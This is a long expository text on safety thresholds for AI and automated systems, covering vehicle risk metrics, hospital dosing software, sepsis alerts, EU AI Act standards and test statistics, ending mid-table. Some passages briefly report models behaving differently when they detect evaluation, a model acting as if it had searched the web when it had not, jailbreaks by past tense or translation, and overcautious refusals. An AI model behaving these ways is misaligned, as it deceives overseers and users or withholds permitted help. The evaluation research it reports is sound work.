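The usual baseline for automated vehicles is a human driver. In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry concluded that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, a condition the commission called a positive balance of risks. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the German car industry adopted this condition as its main guide to acceptable safety.

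### Why a net reduction in harm may not be enough

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, argue that causing less harm overall than human drivers is necessary but not sufficient for automated vehicles, and is harder to establish than it sounds. A new automated car in fair weather on empty streets would easily be safer than the average human driver, whose car is 12 years old and who sometimes drives through snow or while drunk. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, so a company could appear to have made driving several times safer just by operating on safer roads.

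Even a comparison on similar roads can hide what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose human drivers in ordinary cars kill 100 people over a certain distance. Over the same distance in newer cars with automatic emergency braking, human drivers kill 80 and the computer driver kills 90. The manufacturer can truthfully report 10% fewer deaths than in ordinary cars. But the brakes account for the whole improvement, and switching on the computer driver in these newer cars raises deaths by 12.5%. Koopman and Widen cite Goodall's analysis of a driver-assistance feature. After adjustment, its early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, although their cars were still said to be much safer than the average American car.

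They propose six criteria that an automated vehicle should meet at the same time.

| Criterion | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Less harm than human drivers in comparable cars and conditions | Taking credit for better brakes or easier roads |
| No net transfer of risk to vulnerable or disadvantaged groups | Fewer deaths overall but more among pedestrians |
| Almost no negligent driving, and competent defensive driving | Running red lights, or causing crashes for which other drivers get the blame |
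| Conformity with the industry's own safety standards | Relying on road tests alone to predict deaths |
| No unreasonable risk from any single behaviour | Offsetting one dangerous feature with gains elsewhere |
| Attention to ethics and fairness, including accountability | Blaming a test driver for a company's poor safety practices |

The criterion on negligence comes from the way courts treat people. Someone who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If a computer driver runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, the court will ask what happened at that junction, not how often the company's cars crash. American regulators also tend to act on particular behaviours. Tesla, for example, had to recall cars that rolled through stop signs, regardless of their overall crash rate.

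Legal blame is also too narrow a measure. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of robotaxis that brake for no visible reason, so that other cars hit them from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The law might blame the following driver every time, yet the robotaxis would have doubled the number of these crashes. Koopman and Widen therefore want companies to count all crashes, including those where their vehicle was not at fault.

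A serious counterargument, which Koopman and Widen attribute to Kalra and Groves, is that waiting for a nearly perfect system leads to avoidable deaths. If human drivers kill 1,000 people a year on some set of roads and automated cars would kill 900, each year of delay results in 100 additional deaths, even if the reason for the delay is fairness to pedestrians. Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can measure the promised reduction when a company first deploys its cars, and that today's road users would bear the risk for the benefit of future ones. Their reply is persuasive for an untested system but weaker for one with a long record of fewer deaths.

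Koopman and Widen's criteria can also conflict with the aim of reducing deaths. They suggest that a car facing an unavoidable crash should never steer into someone who was not already in danger, even if doing so would save several passengers. They concede that this may not minimise total harm, but defend it as simple and consistent with the German commission's rules. Most of the six criteria also have no number attached. Engineers must still choose a rate for "vanishingly small" negligence, for example. Public opinion doesn't settle the number either. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu and others, which found that people might tolerate automated cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

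### From a tolerated harm to a threshold

Once someone has chosen a tolerable amount of harm, analysts can work backwards to the threshold for a hazardous state. Let T be the number of serious harms tolerated per year, N the number of uses per year, and p the probability that a hazardous state ends in serious harm. The highest allowed rate of hazardous states per use is:

h = T / (N × p)

Suppose the hospital's software recommends 100,000 doses a year and the hospital tolerates an average of one serious harm a year. The hazardous state is a dangerous recommendation in the ordering system. Pharmacists miss 3% of these, and two thirds of the doses they miss cause serious harm, so the probability that a dangerous recommendation causes serious harm is p = 0.03 × 2/3 = 0.02. The threshold is therefore 1 / (100,000 × 0.02) = 0.0005, or 5 dangerous recommendations in 10,000. This allows 50 dangerous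 recommendations a year, which is the number the first model makes.

If the pharmacists come to rely on the software and miss 9% instead of 3%, p rises to 6% and the threshold falls to a third of its former value. The software has not changed, but it now causes an average of three serious harms a year and no longer meets the limit.

| Dangerous recommendations that pharmacists miss | Chance that one ends in serious harm | Allowed per year | Allowed per 10,000 uses |
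|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 50 | 5 |
| 9% | 6% | 16.7 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 13.3% | 7.5 | 0.75 |

The last row describes the ward under the second model. The model produces 20 dangerous recommendations a year, which is within the original limit of 50 but above the new limit of 7.5. A supplier that tests the model alone against a fixed limit of 50 would report a pass, while the ward could expect 20 × 0.133 = 2.7 serious harms a year.

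The hospital can also hold the model's error rate constant and set the threshold for the pharmacists. With 50 dangerous recommendations a year, they may miss at most 3%. The requirement that pharmacists stop at least 99% of planted errors is stricter, corresponding to 50 × 0.01 × 2/3 = 0.33 serious harms a year, or one every three years. A manager who sets the requirement at 99% is therefore also deciding how much serious harm to patients is acceptable, perhaps without noticing.

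T is an average. If harms occur independently and average one a year, two or more will occur in about 26% of years, so a hospital that means "never more than one a year" needs a lower threshold. T may also have to cover several hazards. If the hospital reserves half of its tolerated harm for mistakes in the patient records, the software's threshold halves to 2.5 in 10,000.

The most fragile term is p, because it summarises how people behave. An average of 3% may conceal a much higher rate for rare drugs, which could be the same drugs the software gets wrong. The hospital also has to keep measuring p after installing the software. (Showing that a measured rate really is below a threshold raises statistical problems of its own.)

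### A variable for the people around the system

One proposal would represent these influences explicitly in the equation for risk. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, in *The Missing Variable* (December 2025), start from a standard definition by Kaplan and Garrick, in which risk is a set of scenarios, each with a likelihood f and consequences c:

R = { (scenario, f, c), ... }

They reviewed standards and research on risk evaluation and found no equation with an explicit term for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. They therefore add a variable for "socio-technical alignment", or STA:

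R = STA × { (scenario, f, c), ... }

STA can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it, and a higher value increases it. STA depends on three other variables, which are technical alignment (for example, whether operators can see what the AI system does and where its limits are), human alignment (operators' competence and trust) and organisational alignment (safety culture and training). STA can fall below 1 only if all three are adequate.

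Flehmig and colleagues examine a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI model predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds and warns the operators, who can then act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The paper compares a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI model and a check on its input data. In the usual analysis, the additions reduce risk because the model misses fewer leaks. But the operators also have to understand the monitor and decide what to do when its output conflicts with the model's. If they haven't been trained for that, the design with the additions could be more dangerous than the basic one.

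The warning is sound and matches what happened to the hospital's pharmacists, but it is unclear whether anyone can measure STA. Flehmig and colleagues give no value for either design, so their comparison shows only the direction in which STA might shift the result. They acknowledge that data may be lacking, that they have not settled how to weight the three parts, and that the case is not a formal validation.

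They also do not specify the function that combines the equation's three parts. A plain average would not work, because values of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.4 average 0.8, which would reduce the risk despite a serious weakness in one part. Taking the highest value, 1.4, would avoid that but ignore any improvement in the other two. They do not explain why the scale stops at 2 either. They say the multiplication sign "indicates interaction", but if it means ordinary multiplication of the likelihoods, poor alignment can at most double the risk compared with sufficient alignment, whereas the pharmacists' growing reliance tripled it.

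Using STA also risks counting the same influence twice. An analyst who has raised p from 2% to 6% has already included the pharmacists' behaviour, so multiplying by a high STA would overstate the risk. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional equation can capture such influences indirectly, but they worry that analysts using it will overlook them. STA could be useful as a reminder to ask about training, trust and workload. To set a threshold, the hospital would do better to plant errors and count how many the pharmacists miss, because that number has a clear meaning.

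### Thresholds from law and convention

Many thresholds are set without calculating how much harm to tolerate. For example, the 80% ratio that analysts apply to lending software comes from the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four American federal agencies adopted in 1978. If the selection rate for a racial, ethnic or sex group was less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies would generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact.

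Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 was a reason to investigate. It did not prove illegal discrimination, because an employer could still defend the test by showing that it measured what the job required. The guidelines also allowed smaller gaps to count as evidence of discrimination if they were statistically and practically significant. A developer who writes "fair if the ratio is at least 0.80" has turned a reason to investigate into a safety threshold and, if the software is for lending, has also applied the rule outside employment law.

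The ratio can be misleading when approval rates are high or groups are small. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92 and the software passes, yet the second group's rejection rate is five times the first's (10% against 2%). If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.60, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.80. A threshold's effect also depends on who enforces it. In April 2025, an executive order directed American federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone.

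Under ISO 21448, car manufacturers choose and justify their own acceptance criterion. An annex shows how to calculate a rate of hazardous behaviour from a tolerable accident rate. Engineers divide the tolerable accident rate by three probabilities: that the situation makes the behaviour dangerous, that nobody can then prevent the accident, and that the accident causes harm of the relevant severity.

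Suppose a car sometimes brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, and the manufacturer tolerates one severe injury from this error in 10 million hours. Another car is close behind 10% of the time, its driver fails to stop in 20% of those cases, and 5% of the resulting collisions cause a severe injury. The probability that a false braking causes a severe injury is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, so the car may brake falsely at most once in 10,000 hours. In denser traffic, with a car close behind 40% of the time, the limit would be once in 40,000 hours.

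Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the systems' purpose. Providers must choose the measure and the limit before seeing the results, which makes it harder to adjust the limit so that the system passes. The article sets no numerical limits itself. It also requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", without specifying who makes that judgment.

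These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish standards that explain how to comply. The 2027 date would probably apply to the bank's lending software, and the 2028 date to the hospital's dosing software, as a medical device.

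The supporting standard on risk is still unfinished. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, issued a draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), in May 2026. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, covering health, safety and fundamental rights, but does not specify an acceptable level. DIN, the German standards body, took comments on the draft until 11 November 2026, according to its listing for *AI Risk Management* (2026).

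CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that AI standards could skip the usual final vote if the consultation went well, with any comments held over for the next version. The European Commission then checks whether a standard reflects the law. A standard that passes and appears in the EU's Official Journal gives a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a provider who follows it has met the matching legal duties, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A separate standard on quality management reached that stage on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

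If the risk standard keeps its present form, two suppliers could sell similar dosing software with different safety thresholds. One might tolerate one serious harm a year and the other five, so the second supplier's software could make five times as many dangerous recommendations. Both suppliers could follow the standard as long as they justified their criteria. A fixed European figure would prevent this, but it would be hard to find one that suited drug doses, loan decisions and police work.

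### Who decides what is acceptable

Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation a public authority, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Under the draft European standard, the provider of an AI system would set the limit for its own system, even though it profits from the system and its customers' patients or applicants bear much of the risk. The provider knows its system best, and authorities can challenge a weak justification. But an outsider would struggle to show that a limit is too lax when the law contains no figure to compare it with.

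Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, wrote in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Because the public did not have enough information to form an opinion, he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk, which the public, experts and Parliament could then debate. On this view, experts estimate the risk and propose a limit, but the limit's authority comes from the debate.

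Public concern can also lead authorities to act when the measured risk is low. Between 1994 and 1999, the yearly risk of death from gas in British homes and elsewhere was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is in HSE's broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some of the deaths occurred when landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, in danger. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although the historical risk was low and the government normally reserved licensing for dangers such as explosives.

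*Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, August 2026) argues that keeping a risk below an acceptance criterion "does not imply reaching societal acceptance". The paper is about air defence systems near towns, but it also draws on civilian safety engineering. A risk criterion combines only the probability and severity of harm, while people also care about who causes the harm, how it comes about, and whether they trust those in charge. The gas deaths fit this account, because the public sees a tenant's death from a landlord's neglect differently from one caused by an unforeseeable fault, even though the statistics count them equally.

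Acceptance of the same system can also change with circumstances. Braun and colleagues suspect that in peacetime people would barely tolerate a defensive missile launching by accident and hitting a civilian building, but might judge the same risk quite differently under threat of attack. Such systems can take decades to develop, so engineers have to choose safety criteria for a political situation they cannot foresee.

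The distinction matters when a company responds to public objections by citing a threshold it has met. If residents of the dry valley complain that the grid alarm protects the city better than it protects them, telling them that it detects 92% of faults overall would not address their complaint.

People may accept a system that is unsafe. Patients who have never heard of the dosing software will not complain about it, and a popular system can cause more harm than its users realise. Acceptance is good evidence of what people consider tolerable only if they know the risk and can refuse it. Braun and colleagues recommend honest communication about the balance of risks, but they also want defence authorities to withhold details that could help an attacker. If those details include the risks themselves, the people living near a missile battery cannot properly judge whether to accept them.

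Some researchers cited by Ziosi and colleagues suggest that the public should help set criteria for AI, for example through panels of several stakeholder groups. A hospital could present its figure of one serious harm a year, and the cost of reducing it, to a panel of patients, nurses and pharmacists. The members might still disagree even if they all understood the calculation. For example, a pharmacist might want more time for each check, while a patient might want pain relief sooner. HSE acknowledges that agreement is difficult when people's fundamental values differ.

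## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

A reading beyond the threshold is only evidence of a hazardous state. For example, a breathing sensor on the painkiller drip may slip and report slow breathing in a patient who is breathing well, which is a false alarm. In a missed hazard, the reading stays within the threshold although the patient is in danger. A stricter threshold usually reduces missed hazards but causes more false alarms.

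### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of hazardous cases in which it raises an alarm. Its specificity is the share of safe cases in which it raises no alarm. Suppose a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 10,000 cases, of which 1% are hazardous.

| | Hazardous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
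| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are real, or about 8%. The monitor errs on the same proportion of safe and hazardous cases, but there are 99 times as many safe ones. Raising the sensitivity to 99% would increase the share of real alarms only to 9%, while raising the specificity to 99% would increase it to 48%. If only 5 cases in 10,000 were hazardous, the rate the hospital allows for its dosing software, fewer than 1 in 200 of the original monitor's alarms would be real.

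The Epic Sepsis Model is widely used American hospital software that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested its second version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston while staff could not see the scores. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. At a threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, or six false alerts for each true one. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and Tuttle and colleagues also made a count closer to what a nurse would see on the screen. When they assessed predictions hour by hour, and counted an alert as true only if sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts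 for each true one.

A threshold that works in one hospital may not work in another. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the same software at four American health systems after each had tuned it to its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed more cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown this.

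The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a hazard is 50 times as bad as answering a false alarm, it is worth responding whenever the chance of a real hazard exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. So if 8% of a monitor's alarms are real, staff should answer every one. This assumes that the harm from each false alarm doesn't grow as false alarms accumulate.

### What false alarms do to the people who respond

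Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about the alerts in their hospitals' record systems. Some doctors no longer noticed certain alerts. Others recognised an alert by its colour or title and closed it without reading the rest. One compared the work to "whack-a-mole". Making a mistake could prompt a doctor to start reading alerts again, but the habit of dismissing them tended to come back.

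Larger datasets support the same conclusion. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* examined alerts from a trial that encouraged doctors to reduce patients' medications. The estimated chance that a doctor acted on an alert was 0.69%, and each additional alert in the same encounter was associated with roughly half the odds of action. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covered 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately disabled alarms.

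Most of this evidence concerns alerts in general. For AI alerts, *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and found that alert fatigue was the factor most strongly associated with an intention to override. The survey recorded intentions, not behaviour. It also asked everything at one time, so it cannot show that fatigue came before the intention to override. About 27% of the nurses had the opposite problem and tended to trust AI too much.

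A high override rate does not prove that staff are careless, because, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out, an override may be a justified clinical decision. Someone who responded perfectly to the monitor in the table would dismiss 92% of its alarms. A better measure is the share of real alarms that staff act on, which the hospital can estimate by planting errors.

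The share of real alarms that staff act on can reverse the ranking of two thresholds. Suppose a strict threshold catches 95% of hazards but sets off so many alarms that staff act on only half of the real ones. The monitor and staff together then stop 47.5% of hazards. If a looser threshold catches 80% and staff act on 90% of those, they stop 72%. An analyst who drew the system boundary around the monitor alone would choose the strict threshold, even though it leads to fewer hazards being stopped.

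Muting repeated alerts, a common remedy, can hide an alert that matters. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert, its ability to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients fell almost to chance. They suggest that early false alerts had muted later true ones.

False alarms can also do harm directly. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports on a lawsuit by students in Maryland over an AI system that scans school camera footage for guns. The complaint alleges that in October 2025 police drew their guns on four teenagers, then handcuffed and searched them, over what turned out to be a bag of Doritos. The original alert had already been cancelled. Company staff review alerts before school officials see them, so the design included a check for false alarms, but cancelling an alert prevents harm only if it stops the people who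 are about to act on it.

The local school district had connected the system to more than 7,000 cameras. If each camera gave one false alarm in ten years, reviewers would still see about two a day. A school may eventually switch its detector off, leaving it unable to detect any guns. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a school that did this after a different system kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

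### Testing before release

Before release, the question is usually whether a system's failure rate is below its threshold. A test with no failures cannot show that the rate is zero, but it does set an upper bound. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

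(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons claimed that their operations carried no risk of death because none of their patients had died, but a hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 3%.

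To show that its dosing software makes fewer than 5 dangerous recommendations in 10,000, the hospital therefore needs 3/0.0005 = 6,000 trials without a failure. If pharmacists miss 9% of dangerous recommendations, it needs 18,000, because the threshold is stricter when people catch fewer of the software's errors.

Satisfactory systems often fail this test.

| True failures per 10,000 | Chance of 6,000 clean trials |
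|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 2.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 74% |

Software that is twice as safe as required has only a 22% chance of passing. The hospital could run a longer test and allow one failure in about 9,500 trials, which would raise that chance to 31%. It has to choose the plan in advance, because if testers may extend the test whenever failures exceed the limit, unsafe software will pass more than 5% of the time.

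Test sets for AI are often much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight sets of questions used to test language models, the largest of which had 2,100 questions. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. A run with no failures on AdvBench gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

Kaur also considers how strongly a clean run counts as evidence that a model is safe. On AdvBench, a clean run is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time, so it is good evidence for the safer model. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model and is hardly evidence. Kaur calculates that with 100,000 prompts, a clean run less than doubles the odds in favour of the safer model once the higher rate is below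 about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur wants developers to rely on other kinds of evidence rather than larger benchmarks.

### Independent trials and representative cases

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, and these are hard to obtain because testers often write many variations of a few cases. Suppose the hospital makes its 6,000 trials from 240 patient records, changing the age, weight or wording to get 25 versions of each. A flaw that affects one version will probably affect others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

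effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each case and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 6,000 trials count as about 1,765 independent trials. The upper bound rises from 5 to about 17 failures in 10,000. Kaur describes the correction as an approximation, but clustering certainly makes a run with no failures less informative.

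*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) is a good example of how to calculate margins of error when a test repeats the same tasks many times. The benchmark tests whether AI models that can interpret images give or carry out unsafe instructions for a robot. Each of its eleven tasks combines a harmless request with a danger in the scene. In one, someone asks for a knife to be moved off a chopping board when the only free surface is a child's toy box. Six models produced 11,480 episodes, but repetitions of a task differed only through the randomness in a model's answers, so Alt treated the tasks rather than the episodes as the independent units.

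The same benchmark shows why test cases have to resemble real use. Models chose the dangerous action in 14% of episodes when they answered questions in a chat about what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The rate for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, while the three models whose weights are not public showed no measurable increase. A correctly calculated bound from the DeepSeek model's chat tests could therefore have been useless for judging its behavior when controlling the robot arm.

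*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not match the mix of conditions in which a system will operate. Language models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested, which, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), can invalidate the measurement. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

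In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. As an alternative to these evaluations, they took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The new replies looked like tests about as rarely as real conversations did.

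The forecasts from this method were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product, not to changes in what users asked. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

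Replaying old cases would help the hospital less, because old records cannot show how carefully its pharmacists will check a new model.

### Results close to the limit

When a measured value is close to the threshold, chance alone can decide on which side it falls. Suppose an employer's software selects 42 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another. The ratio is 0.84, which appears to meet the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines. The usual way to calculate a margin of error for a ratio is to work with its logarithm, whose standard error is:

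√(1/42 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) ≈ 0.154

The 95% interval runs from 0.84 × e^(−1.96 × 0.154) to 0.84 × e^(1.96 × 0.154), or about 0.62 to 1.14. The data are compatible with a serious breach of the rule and also with software that slightly favours the first group. With the same selection rates, the employer would need about 3,900 applicants in each group to put the whole interval above 0.80, and few employers have that many.

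The bank's lending software is a clearer case. With 1,000 applicants in each group, its ratio of 0.70 has an interval of about 0.63 to 0.78, so chance is unlikely to explain a breach that large.

Someone has to decide in advance whether uncertain results count as a pass or a fail. The employer's software passes under a rule that fails software only when the data show a breach, but it fails under a rule that requires the data to rule one out. The first rule also gives an employer a reason to collect little data, because small samples rarely provide enough evidence to show a breach.

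The threshold can be uncertain as well as the measurement. The hospital's estimate that pharmacists miss 3% of dangerous recommendations is based on only 400 planted errors, so its 95% interval is about 1.7% to 5.2%. The threshold of 5 in 10,000 was calculated from that estimate, and recalculating it with the ends of the interval gives a range of 2.9 to 8.7 in 10,000. A cautious hospital would use 2.9 in 10,000 until it had planted more errors.

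### Monitoring a system in use

A system that met its threshold at release may not meet it a year later. Its inputs can drift, as when a hospital opens a kidney unit and starts treating patients who need different doses. People's behaviour can drift too. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

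Drift can also corrupt the records that analysts use to measure it. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the criteria for counting a patient as having sepsis included doctors having ordered tests and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model arrived, so the effect was probably small there, but it could be larger at a hospital that had never used such alerts.

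The hospital can detect drift by counting overdoses, but only after patients have been harmed. A leading indicator is a measure that changes before harm occurs. Leveson's *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program* derives such indicators from the assumptions a system's safety depends on, including those about management as well as engineering. The dosing software's threshold is based on the assumptions that pharmacists miss no more than 3% of dangerous recommendations and that the software recommends about 100,000 doses a year. The hospital can track both numbers. It might also track the time pharmacists spend on each check, which could fall before their error rate rises.

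UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, builds this idea into the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use. The standard requires a safety case and also safety performance indicators, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes as metrics that use a "threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case".

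If the hospital adopted this approach, one claim in its safety case might be that pharmacists stop at least 97% of dangerous recommendations. The indicator would be the percentage of planted errors they stop each month. If it fell to 91%, the claim and any conclusion that rested on it would no longer hold, even if no patient had yet received a wrong dose. Managers might treat the same fall in an ordinary performance target as a staffing matter, but tying the number to a claim makes clear which part of the safety argument has failed.

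### Acting before the limit

The trigger for a response, also called an action limit, has to come far enough before the safety limit to allow for the time a repair takes. If a failure rate is rising steadily:

action limit = safety limit − weekly rise × (weeks to detect + weeks to repair)

Suppose the electricity company allows its grid alarm to miss at most 10% of faults, and the rate of missed faults rises by half a percentage point a week as sensors age. Engineers need four weeks to confirm the rise with staged faults and two weeks to repair the system. The rate will rise by 3 points in those six weeks, so they have to start by the time it reaches 7%. An alarm that misses 8% of faults still meets the safety limit, but if engineers start only then, it will be missing 11% by the time they finish.

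A faster response allows a higher action limit. If the company could send out extra patrols within a day of confirming the problem, it would not have to allow for the two weeks of repair and could wait until 8%. Measurement error requires a lower limit. With 400 staged faults, a measured rate of 7% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, so engineers who want to be fairly sure of acting in time would act at a reading of about 4.5%. If the alarm normally misses 4% to 5% of faults, readings would reach that limit often, and the engineers might start to ignore it as the doctors ignored their alerts.

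The formula also assumes a steady rise. A software update can take the failure rate from 4% to 15% overnight, and no action limit gives warning of that. The company has to test the update before installing it, or install it on a few lines first.

### When a measure becomes a target

A common objection to safety thresholds is that a measure stops tracking safety once people have a reason to score well on it (Goodhart's law). This differs from a lack of construct validity, because the measure may have been sound when the analyst chose it. If the hospital pays its supplier according to the number of dangerous recommendations, the supplier can set the software to make no recommendation for difficult patients. The number falls, but tired doctors then work out the hardest doses themselves. Likewise, the pharmacists may learn to recognise planted errors.

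The same thing can happen without any intention to cheat. Kaur distinguishes a model that refuses particular wordings of a harmful request from one that avoids the harm however someone asks for it. Developers who train a model until it passes a public set of prompts may get only the first kind. Published attacks have succeeded by rewriting a request in the past tense or translating it into another language.

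One reply is to use several measures that are hard to improve all at once with the same trick. In SayDo, every dangerous task has a harmless counterpart, such as moving a wooden spoon instead of a knife. A model that refused everything would pass all the dangerous tasks but fail all the harmless ones. Alt found signs of this overcaution in the safest models, which the rate of unsafe actions alone would not have shown. The hospital could similarly track how many patients get no recommendation and how many are left in pain.

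Kaur also recommends that outside bodies keep some tests secret and that independent evaluators judge whether a test supports the developer's claim. These checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If unsafe software has a 20% chance of passing each of two independent checks, it has a 4% chance of passing both. If the second check reuses the ideas of the first, the chance of passing both stays near 20%. Kaur's comparison of AdvBench with HarmBench, another popular set of harmful requests, suggests that the two sets partly overlap, so passing both is weaker evidence of safety than passing two independent tests.

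Tracking more indicators produces more false alarms. If the hospital tracks 20 independent indicators and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, at least one will give a false alarm in about 64% of months. The hospital therefore needs to decide beforehand which indicators justify stopping the software and which only call for a closer look. It should also keep counting actual overdoses, even though this is slow, because a supplier cannot easily improve that number without protecting patients. But ward staff can still lower the count by not reporting mistakes, which they are more likely to do if managers punish them for the total.

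## The definitions applied to four AI systems

Researchers have used STPA, the method that starts from losses and looks for unsafe control actions, on AI systems that people were building or already using. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, analysed three:

- A linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, warns doctors that a preterm infant may be developing sepsis.
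- A controller for an artificial pancreas, under development in Canada, uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to decide how much insulin a diabetic patient receives.
- Text-to-image tools generate pictures from written prompts. A filmmaker uses one to make a storyboard, a set of pictures that shows a client how a video will look.

A fourth case, the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, lets us compare the definitions with an actual loss.

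Rismani carried out the three STPA analyses, checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and had the co-authors review the results. The analyses drew on different sources of information.

| System | Who informed the analysis | Stage of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Two experts who were building the model, and a published paper about it | Running in the background, with no effect on care |
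| Insulin controller | Two reinforcement-learning researchers, in regular meetings over eight months | Research |
| Storyboards | Eight developers, evaluators and managers in interviews, and 15 artists in a workshop | In public use, though the analysis covers no particular product |

The losses range from an infant's death to an artist's loss of creativity. Rismani and colleagues sort them into three types.

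| Type of loss | Sepsis warning | Insulin controller | Storyboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Death or injury | Death or injury | None |
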